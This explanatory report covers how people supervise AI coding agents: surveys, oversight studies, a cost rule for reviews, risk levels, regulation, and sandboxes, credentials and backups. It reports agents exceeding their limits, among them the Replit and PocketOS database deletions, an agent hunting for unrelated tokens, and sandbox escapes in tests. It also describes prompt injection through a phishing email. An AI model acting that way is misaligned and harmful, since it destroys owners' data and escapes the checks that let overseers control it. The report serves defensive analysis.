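# Human oversight of AI coding agents in high-stakes work: supervising, checking and approving what agents do

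## What coding agents do and what their supervisors do

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a software task and carries it out by reading files, running commands and changing code. Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly finished the line a person was typing, while an agent takes a goal in ordinary language and works on it independently, sometimes for hours. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

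Oversight means everything people do to direct, check, correct or stop an agent before, during and after its work. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and relies on it heavily, holds that the work still needs people, especially when the stakes are high, such as when a faulty change could expose customers' data or take down a service that others depend on. Their role is easier to follow in a low-stakes task.

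### One small task, from instruction to live system

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much development work the company has handed to AI, gives "The export button isn't working, please fix it" as an example of a job for a newcomer. Suppose an engineer types that sentence into Claude Code. The agent searches the codebase (all the product's source code) for the button, opens the file that defines it, and finds that the button still calls a function by an old name. It corrects the name and runs the product's tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.

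Each of those actions is a tool call. Reading one file is usually harmless, but an agent that can run a test command can often also run a command that deletes a folder. Before a tool call runs, the engineer may therefore see a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that one action. How often these prompts appear depends on the settings, but an agent can take many actions that might need approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred.

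For the same study, an AI model read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only about 20% of those about how to do it. Likewise, the engineer wanted the export button to work, and the agent chose which file to open and which line to change.

Even if the tests pass, nothing has changed for customers yet, because the repair exists only in a working copy of the code. The next step is a pull request, a proposed change with the altered lines marked. Colleagues can read and comment on it before it is merged, or accepted into the code the whole team shares. AI systems also review pull requests. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws before changes can merge. Deployment then puts the new version on the machines customers use, so they get the repaired export button along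 with any mistakes everyone missed. Some companies deploy automatically after each merge, so the decision to merge is the last one a person makes.

Code that charges credit cards can go through the same prompts and the same merge as code for an export button, but carelessly approving the payment code does much more harm.

### Where "active supervision" comes from

The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report*, a set of predictions for organizations adopting coding agents, describes the human share of this work as "active supervision, validation, and human judgment", without defining the three terms. The foreword credits the company's Societal Impacts team and adds "human judgment" to the wording in that team's earlier staff survey, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which refers to "active supervision and validation, especially in high-stakes work".

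In August 2025 the team surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them at length. On average, they reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0-20% of it. To explain the low figure, engineers described going back and forth with Claude and checking its output, particularly on complex tasks and where code quality was critical. The phrase began as a summary of what engineers said about their own habits, and the published results don't include a count of how often they checked Claude's output.

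The delegation figure is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, offered five bands of 20 percentage points, so an engineer who would delegate nothing and one who would delegate a fifth of the job picked the same answer. It also didn't define "fully delegate". Anthropic acknowledged that some respondents may have understood it as work that needs no verification, and others as work reliable enough for light oversight. Two engineers who both skim every change before accepting it could therefore give different answers. One using the first definition would have to choose the bottom band, while one using the second might choose 40-60%.

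The 132 respondents also all worked at one AI company and had early access to its newest tools. About half answered a general call on internal chat channels and the rest answered direct messages, so people with strong feelings about Claude may well have been more likely to reply. Respondents gave their names, which Anthropic warned could have inflated praise for its product, though employees might equally have wanted to look careful, which would lower the delegation figure. Anthropic left most of this out of the trends report. In the foreword, it attributed the 0-20% to "developers" without qualification and omitted the "more than half".

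The survey team also examined 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025, which complicate the picture of close supervision. Over those six months, the longest run of tool calls without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human inputs fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that Claude required less oversight, but the figures show only that engineers steered Claude less. An engineer who typed nothing for half an hour and then read every changed line would leave the same transcript as one who read none of them.

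### What has changed since the survey

The most capable models at the time of the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both now several generations old. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, it wrote more than 80%. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese financial news site, cites an amended securities filing as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the codebase in September 2026. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's stock market filing in the French trade publication LeMagIT, had already put the share at 90%.

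The volume of code has grown even faster than Claude's share of it. According to the filing, as relayed by 金融界, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as the 2024 average. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was 8 times for the typical engineer, and the company warned that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is so large that the two figures may count different things. Anthropic has also begun to measure the delegation of whole pieces of work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

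None of these figures measures oversight. A line counts as Claude's whether an engineer studied it closely or never opened the file, so Claude could in principle write 90% of the code while engineers fully delegate very little of their work. Anthropic describes its engineers as "directing and reviewing" what Claude writes. But someone who contributes many times as much code as in 2024 cannot give each line as much attention as before, unless something other than a person does most of the reading. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

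A newer survey gives some idea of how opinion has moved, although its question was different. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers about 9,700 users of Anthropic's products. About a third thought AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% put the share at 60 to 90%, and around 4% believed it could do their entire job. The headline's "half" combines these groups, so it includes people who said 30%. The respondents included users of a chatbot and an office assistant as well as users of Claude Code, and people may still check the tasks that AI can handle.

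### Two maps of oversight work

Surveys of this kind don't show what a supervisor does between the first instruction and the merge. Two studies from 2026 investigated this, one by interviewing developers and the other by watching them.

Three Microsoft researchers, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, drew on hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers sorted what they heard into four forms of oversight:

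- **Control in advance** (their term is "a priori control") means setting limits and standing instructions before handing over a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Joint planning** ("co-planning") means working out the approach with the agent before it starts, and cutting the job into pieces small enough to test separately.
- **Real-time monitoring** means following the agent's log or its stated reasoning as it works, and pausing or stopping it when something looks wrong.
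- **Review afterwards** ("post hoc review") means examining the finished work, by reading the changed code or running tests, and sending it back if it falls short.

The interviewees talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They rarely monitored it in real time, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was related to task size, since the developers handed over small tasks that the agent finished quickly, leaving little to watch. We can't tell from these interviews whether people also skip monitoring when a job runs for a day. The division into before, during and after partly reflects the order in which the interviewer asked about the work, and the researchers present it as a way to organize their findings, not as a complete list.

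*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examines how far an older theory of how people supervise machines, such as autopilots and industrial robots, applies to coding agents. The theory, by the automation researcher Thomas Sheridan, has five stages. The supervisor plans the job (Plan), translates the plan into commands (Teach), watches the machine carry them out (Monitor), steps in when necessary (Intervene) and draws lessons for next time (Learn). The team observed 19 developers over video calls. Each worked for about 40 minutes on a task from one of their own projects while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise.

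Sheridan's five stages became seven. Plan now included the first round of teaching, because a plan in plain English already serves as the agent's instructions. Monitor became three stages, as developers distinguished between watching the agent (Monitor), leaving it to run while they did something else (Wait), and assessing the finished result (Review). When the result was wrong, they either prompted the agent again (Teach) or corrected the code themselves (Manual Fix), then returned to Review, repeating the cycle if necessary. Learn became Update Assets, an optional stage in which the developer writes the lesson into a file that the agent will read on later tasks.

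Participants treated waiting as an ordinary part of supervising, although it doesn't fit the word "active" well. Some instructed another agent while they waited, and one said they did other work or just watched YouTube.

The developers had heard an explanation of Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the results. The researchers also applied the seven stages to developers' discussions on Reddit. In a first batch of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned Review, 204 Plan and 73 Monitor. People may find review more interesting to write about, but the imbalance matches what the Microsoft team had heard in interviews a year earlier.

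The two maps match fairly well when applied to the export button, and the three terms in Anthropic's phrase can be placed on them. The last column is an interpretation in which supervision means directing and correcting the agent, validation means finding out whether the result is right, and judgment means deciding what to ask for and what to accept.

| Point in the task | Four forms (interviews) | Seven stages (observation) | Closest term |
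|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits and standing instructions | Control in advance | Plan, Update Assets | Supervision |
| Agreeing on how to repair the button | Joint planning | Plan | Judgment |
| The agent at work | Real-time monitoring | Monitor, Wait | Supervision |
| Testing and reading the repair | Review afterwards | Review | Validation |
| Having it corrected | Review afterwards | Teach, Manual Fix | Supervision |
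| Merging and deploying | No separate form | No separate stage | Judgment |

Of the three, judgment is the hardest to assign to a row. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that a plan never captures everything they want, and that in review they look for "the gap between my intent and the result". A test can show that the export button produces a file, but someone still has to decide whether that file should contain customers' home addresses. That question may not occur to anyone until they open the file.

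The bottom row is nearly empty because both studies focus on a developer working with an agent. In the observational study, the cycle ends when the developer is satisfied and moves on to the next task. For a live system, though, the decisions to merge and deploy are the ones that expose other people to a mistake, and a colleague who never saw the agent work may make them.

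## Deciding how much supervision a task needs

An engineer who reviewed every agent-written change with the care that payment code needs would have little time for anything else, so someone has to decide, before the agent starts, how closely to supervise each task. Often nobody makes this decision deliberately, and the tool's default settings determine how much supervision the task gets.

### What makes a task riskier

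The first thing to consider is how large the loss could be if the agent makes a mistake. For instance, a fault in payment code could charge thousands of customers twice.

Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organization and can't take the emails back. People tend to overrate reversibility in software because restoring the previous version of a program takes minutes. Restoring it stops the fault but doesn't undo damage already done, such as a stranger copying someone's address.

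Blast radius means how many systems or people a faulty change can harm. It has little to do with the length of the change, since one altered line in code that fifty programs share can do more damage than a thousand new lines in a single internal report. While the agent is working, the blast radius also depends on what the agent can reach, which may be far more than the task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cybersecurity agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though an investigator may later need them.

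Some results are also much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a button has turned blue, but a fault that appears only when two customers pay at the same moment may go unnoticed during weeks of ordinary use. A security hole can exist even when every feature works and passes its tests.

How much a check reveals depends on who does it. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior engineer. Someone less experienced might well have accepted it. If the supervisor doesn't know the code, the task needs a different supervisor or more checks of other kinds.

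The last property is exposure to outside text. Agents read web pages, emails and bug reports, where an attacker can plant instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. This technique is called prompt injection. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An attacker, unlike an accidental fault, can keep trying until something works and can aim for the worst result the agent's access allows. A harmless-looking task such as summarizing bug reports from the public therefore deserves more care if the agent also holds the password to the customer database.

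### How developers decide now

In interviews for its 2025 staff survey, Anthropic found that engineers tend to delegate work that is easy to verify, self-contained, low-stakes or dull. One praised Claude for everything "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another sent throwaway debugging or research code straight to Claude but kept design problems and conceptually difficult work. Interviewees consistently kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on taste or knowledge of the organization, though many said this boundary keeps changing.

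Dullness is the odd criterion here because it has no connection with risk. Updating the list of employees who may open customer records is dull, but a mistake can expose those records. Survey respondents said that, on average, 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed, so people may be delegating a good deal of work because it is dull.

Engineers also hand over tasks in areas they know little about if the tasks look simple. One who didn't know Linux well was happy to let Claude handle infrastructure problems. But someone who knows little about an area will have trouble telling which of its tasks are simple. Some interviewees used Claude mainly outside their expertise to save time, while others used it only in areas they knew, where they could verify its output.

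Many interviewees described starting with easy tasks and delegating harder ones as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first and eventually for the daily commute. A run of good results is reasonable evidence about similar tasks but weak evidence about rare, serious faults. An engineer who delegates a hundred small repairs would probably see none of these faults, whether they occur once in a thousand changes or once in a million.

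Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who varied their supervision with the kind of software. One read and approved every line added to an established product, partly to catch faults and partly because colleagues rely on the author to know exactly how the code works when they make decisions in meetings about connecting systems. Another sometimes checked an agent's additions to existing code more strictly than a person's. Standards were lower for prototypes. One developer was content to let the agent "just run wild" when they only needed something to demonstrate and didn't care about its design.

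The contrast makes sense, because a prototype usually has few users and few connections to other systems. But light supervision also creates problems later. The developer who let the agent run wild recalled struggling elsewhere to make changes as small as a font size in agent-written code, having never learned how it worked. If a company then releases a prototype to customers, the possible loss grows even though the code hasn't changed. Whoever makes that decision needs to give the code the review it didn't get as a prototype.

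### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule ties these properties together. Let p be the chance that the agent's work contains a serious fault, d the chance that a check catches it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the check, including any delay. On average the check saves p × d × L, so it is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

Size of loss, reversibility and blast radius all affect L. Ease of checking and the supervisor's knowledge affect d and c, and hostile text raises p. The invented figures below show how the rule works for a $50 review.

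| | Prototype | Payments change | Payments change, careless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault (p) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance the review catches it (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Loss if nobody catches it (L) | $200 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Average saving (p × d × L) | $10 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Cost of the review (c) | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Worth it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average loss that remains | $10 | $2,000 | $3,600 |

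The prototype is five times as likely as the payments change to contain a serious fault, but reviewing it costs five times as much as it saves. The same review of the payments change saves forty times its cost.

The careless review in the last column also passes the test, so the rule isn't enough on its own. Even a review that caught only one serious fault in 50 would save $80 and count as worthwhile, but it would leave almost all of the risk in place. For high-stakes work, it's better to apply the rule again to the remaining risk. After the careless review, a second one that caught half of the remaining faults would save another $1,800. This holds only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch the faults the first one missed as any others. Two reviewers who rely on the agent's own summary of its work will tend to miss the same things.

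Reducing L, the possible loss, can be cheaper than adding checks. Suppose the company releases the payments change to one customer in a hundred and can count on noticing any fault before releasing it more widely. The possible loss falls to about $2,000, and the average saving from the review falls to $20, which is less than the $50 the review costs. This holds only if the team notices the fault in time, so it would be unwise to drop the review for a fault that might stay hidden for months.

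The rule is hard to apply in practice, mainly because nobody knows p. With the careful review, the payments check breaks even when one change in 2,000 contains a serious fault. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a team would need about 6,000 comparable changes in a row without a serious fault, and by then it would probably be using a different model. Past changes are an even poorer guide when an attacker is involved, because the attacker may not have started yet.

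The average loss is also a poor guide when a loss is irreversible or has no clear upper limit. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million both average $1,000, but a company with $5 million in the bank survives only the smaller loss. A company's estimate of L can also leave out harm to other people, such as customers whose home addresses have leaked. In these cases it makes more sense to cap the loss before the work starts, for instance with a tested backup and narrower access, or to leave the dangerous action to a person.

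### Four levels of stakes

A team can't run this calculation for every task, but it can sort tasks into a few levels and agree on how much supervision each level needs. The boundaries in this table are a matter of judgment.

| Level | What a serious fault would do | Example | Suitable supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable | Waste the author's time | Prototype with made-up data | Keep the agent away from anything real, then try out the result |
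| Contained | Inconvenience some users until someone reverses the change | Wrong function name behind a button | Run tests, and have one person read the changed lines |
| Serious | Cost many people money, service or privacy, with a costly recovery | Change to payments or login | Agree on the plan first, have someone who knows the code read all of it, add a different kind of check, release gradually |
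| Irreversible or unbounded | Cause harm that nobody can undo or put a limit on | Deleting the only copy of records, software that controls a medical device | Let the agent propose but not act, have a second qualified person check, and don't use an agent if nobody can check its work |

A task belongs at the highest level that any part of it reaches. Repairing the export button from the earlier example is a contained task if the agent only corrects a name. If the agent also changes which columns go into the file, it might add customers' home addresses, and the task becomes serious. The level also depends on the agent's access. An agent building a prototype on a laptop that holds live database passwords could reach the live database and do more harm than wasting the author's time.

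### What laws, standards and official guidance ask

The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance is the joint work of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its main advice, that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, is stricter than the table. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for individuals in August, in a notice about an incident that it linked to agents finding unintended shortcuts.

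Taken literally, the advice would keep agents away from payment code altogether, which fits poorly with practice at companies where agents write most of the code. Yet in the same guidance, the agencies want organizations to classify agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact ones, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. One way to reconcile the two positions is to separate writing code from releasing it. An agent that drafts a payments change in an isolated copy can't charge anyone's card, so the drafting may count as low-risk and the release as high-impact. But a subtle fault in the draft will still reach customers if the person who approves the release misses it.

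Singapore's approach is more permissive. IMDA launched its framework in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA lists ten factors that affect risk. Five affect how severe the harm could be, including access to sensitive data and whether actions can be reversed, and five affect how likely it is, including the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. None of the ten covers how easily a person can check the result, which is the d in the cost rule.

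Before Dayos, an automation company featured in the framework, put an agent to work on its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, how reversible the action was and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes deployments to live systems and changes to security or permissions.

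Reversibility is hard to judge, even for tasks in Dayos's lowest tier. The company treats password resets as fully reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent gives a new password to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor reads in the meantime. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on software licenses but doesn't say how many errors the audits found. Its account therefore shows that a tier system is workable, but not that Dayos's tiers are safe.

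Another of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which lets users and organizations set default permissions for each project. An internal documentation site, or a prototype without passwords to live systems, may justify looser settings for routine edits, whereas a project with access to secrets or deployment tools warrants stricter ones. This resembles the distinction developers already make between prototypes and products, but it depends on what the agent can access rather than what people call the project. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) is less specific. The company wants people to stay in control before high-stakes decisions and accepts that the right balance "varies dramatically across scenarios", but it offers no scale for distinguishing them.

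Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which probably don't include ordinary coding agents. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*, which is based on the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in operation, with measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

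An AI system can become high-risk through its use in a listed field, such as employment, education, migration or access to essential services, or through its role in a product that EU safety law regulates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028.

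General programming isn't a listed use. The amendment also makes the product route less likely to apply, because it narrows the definition of a "safety component". The recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limit the term's safety function to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. They exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or automation, which fairly describes most coding agents.

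A coding agent could still fall under the Act if someone used it for a listed purpose, such as grading job applicants' test programs. More often, an agent helps write a high-risk system. If it writes part of a program that ranks job applicants, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the program when it is in use. The article doesn't require anyone to watch the agent write the program, although the Act's separate rules on quality management apply to how the provider develops it. Even where Article 14 applies, what counts as proof of compliance isn't settled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works.

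Older safety standards can impose stricter requirements on agent-written code, because they apply regardless of who or what wrote it. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has three classes based on the worst harm that a failure could contribute to: no injury, non-serious injury, and serious injury or death. Manufacturers test the complete software system in every class. In the middle class they must also verify the separate units of code and test how the units work together, and in the highest class they must produce a detailed design for each unit as well. When assigning a class, manufacturers assume that the software will fail, which sets p to 1 in the cost rule and avoids the argument over how reliable the human or agent programmer is. As a result, excellent code gets the same heavy treatment as poor code, which a company that sells a photo-sharing app would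 be unlikely to accept.

### Do fixed approval rules make anything safer?

Many engineers would object that fixed approval rules add friction without improving safety. A rule that stops the agent at every command, or sends every change to a second person, mostly interrupts harmless work. People learn that the answer is nearly always yes and stop checking. IMDA also warns that constant approval requests lead to alert fatigue, and it considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale.

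In the invented payments example, suppose dozens of pointless approvals each day cut a reviewer's chance of catching a fault from 0.5 to 0.1. The average saving from each payments review would drop from $2,000 to $400. The pointless approvals would then waste the reviewer's time and also make each payments review worth $1,600 less.

This is a strong argument against many approval rules, but a weaker one against a few. Dayos's engineers approve nothing in the largest tier, which leaves them more attention for the fixes that need it. A fixed rule can also require more than a click. IMDA suggests having reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. If that doubled the cost of the payments review to $100 but raised d from 0.1 back to 0.5, the extra $50 would save $1,600 on average.

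Case-by-case judgment may not do better, since an engineer with a deadline has a reason to see a change as minor. Letting the agent decide when to ask is riskier still, because if hostile text misleads it into treating a deletion as routine, it will also conclude that the deletion needs no approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want system designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. IMDA advises enforcing approval through the system itself where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

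Even with fixed levels, the same pressures can affect which level someone assigns to a task, because the lower level is always faster. A team in a hurry can classify a login change as contained, follow every rule for contained tasks, and release the change after one person has read the changed lines.

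## Limiting what the agent can reach before it starts

A hurried team that assigns a login change to the wrong level can still avoid the worst outcome if the agent cannot reach the live login system. Such limits reduce the possible loss (L in the cost rule) whether or not anyone is watching. Because an agent can destroy a company's data in less time than it takes to read an email, the limits have to be in place before it starts.

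### Instructions and enforced limits

Many coding agents begin a task by reading an instruction file, a text file kept with the code that explains how the project works and what the agent should avoid. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues called it "the most important asset" and was constantly improving it. An instruction file can cover requirements that no technical barrier can, such as keeping home addresses out of exported files. But it needs regular upkeep, and an agent can read a rule and still break it.

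In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing social media posts by the user, Jason Lemkin, reported that a "code and action freeze" was in force at the time. The freeze can't have removed the agent's access to the database, because the deletion succeeded.

An enforced limit, unlike an instruction, works whether or not the agent cooperates. For example, the operating system might block a change to a file, or a server might reject a password. To check whether a limit is enforced, a team can ask what would happen if the agent attempted the forbidden action. If the only safeguard is that someone told the agent not to, the limit is just an instruction.

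All 17 developers interviewed saw a need to constrain agents, but the effort they put into it varied widely. Some spent a lot of time on configuration, while one used the default "agentic mode" and had barely touched the settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to developers relying on prompts instead of standing instructions, and partly to agents the developers couldn't configure themselves. One developer used an agent that another team had set up and didn't think their own team could choose the model.

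The researchers count both instruction files and settings that block something as control in advance, so a developer could spend hours on configuration without enforcing a single limit. The interviews also don't show whether developers who configured more had fewer accidents. But if developers can't reliably steer an agent, they have good reason to put limits outside it.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed environment that lets an agent act without reaching anything outside it. It typically blocks changes to files outside chosen folders, connections to unapproved websites, or both.

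In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) shared the command Claude Code had used to delete most of a user's Mac. The command listed three folders to delete and then `~/`, which stands for the user's home folder. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project would have blocked the deletion of the home folder, but it would still have let the agent delete any of the three folders that were part of the project.

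Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For example, if an agent needs to download a code library, someone has to decide which sites it may contact. When a task fails for lack of access, the quickest fix is to loosen the sandbox, and no one gets a reminder to tighten it afterward.

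Sandboxes can also fail outright. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several cases in which models escaped sandboxes during tests. OpenAI's models, while working on a cybersecurity challenge, exploited a previously unknown flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found an internet connection that its testers hadn't intended and used it to search for answers. The second kind of failure is probably the bigger concern for an ordinary team, because an agent repairing an export button has little reason to look for new security flaws but may well use a connection that someone left open.

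### Credentials and test systems

A sandbox helps less when the agent has a legitimate reason to use an outside service. Its credentials, meaning passwords and tokens (strings of characters that programs use like passwords), then determine what it can do there. A credential restricted to the task might let the agent read one database table for an hour. The agent couldn't use that credential to delete the table, even if it badly misunderstood the job. But someone has to issue separate credentials for different jobs, replace them when they expire, and sort out tasks that stop because the access is too narrow.

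This protection fails if the agent can find a more powerful credential. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking permission. A team therefore has to consider every credential the agent can read, including old, forgotten ones.

Many teams also keep a test system, called staging, where they try out changes before releasing them to the live system, called production. Separating the two prevents a mistake in staging from affecting customers. Anthropic warns that an agent may mistake a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. The company's log of internal incidents includes attempts to run migrations, which change how a database is organized, on a production database.

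A separate test system costs money, and engineers have to keep it similar enough to production for the tests to be informative. The two systems are not fully separate when they share a password or a storage disk, even if they have different names and web addresses.

### Lists of forbidden commands

A list of forbidden commands blocks actions that match certain patterns, such as the standard command for deleting a folder. It is easy to set up and catches some simple accidents. But the same action can be done in many ways, so the list keeps growing and never covers everything. For example, an agent that can't use the delete command can write a short program that deletes the same files.

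Anthropic ran into a similar problem with permissions that let an agent run any code. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, drops the broad permissions that Anthropic knows about, but the company concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A list of forbidden commands is worth having to catch common mistakes, but a team shouldn't rely on it to protect anything it can't risk losing.

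### Backups the agent can't touch

A backup can make deleted data recoverable, but it can't prevent the deletion or undo a leak. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete or overwrite the backup, or a single mistake can destroy both copies. Backups also take up storage space, and someone has to practice restoring from them, because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete or months old.

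A delay before permanent deletion gives similar protection for a limited time. If a service keeps deleted data for two days, for instance, the owner can undo a mistaken deletion that someone notices within that time.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, its coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds. The most detailed account is founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written before anyone had recovered the data. At each step in it, a limit was missing:

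| What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|
| During a routine task in staging, the agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) | An enforced limit on deletion; PocketOS had only written rules |
| It found a token in a file unrelated to the task | Storage for credentials that the agent couldn't read |
| The token, which Crane had created for managing web addresses, could also delete volumes | A credential restricted to its purpose |
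| The volume held production data | Effective separation of staging and production |
| The cloud provider, Railway, carried out the request immediately | A confirmation step or a delay |
| The volume's backups disappeared with it | Backups that the agent couldn't touch |

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. One banned destructive commands in Git, the system that records a project's history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so that rule, read literally, didn't cover what happened. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

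Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But Railway confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

Accounts differ on how the agent got its access. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that PocketOS had allowed the agent to have production-level access, while Crane and Railway both say that the agent found the token by itself. The practical difference is small, since an agent that can read a powerful token can effectively do whatever the token allows.

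Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. According to Crane, every Railway token had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which is that customers could restrict a token to one project or even one environment, such as staging, but the process for creating a token didn't make this option obvious. As Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens limit where someone can act more than what they can do there. A token restricted to production might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

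Keeping the token out of every file the agent could read is the limit that would most clearly have stopped the deletion. Neither account mentions another way for the agent to reach the volume.

Railway's API had no human approval step, though its dashboard already let users undo the same deletion within 48 hours. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor's settings required a person to approve each command.

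The loss turned out to be temporary. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up their own. But Crane couldn't plan around them, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs, which would have made this one easy to undo.

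### How a cleanup script deleted 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared. Press accounts rely on this one developer, and nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of the project on a Windows computer, as Antipov explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), on the Russian security site SecurityLab. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the links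 into the live project and deleted what it found there.

The script deleted 55,550 files by its own count, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. It also damaged the folder that held the project's Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. The agent did not report that it had broken something until the script had finished.

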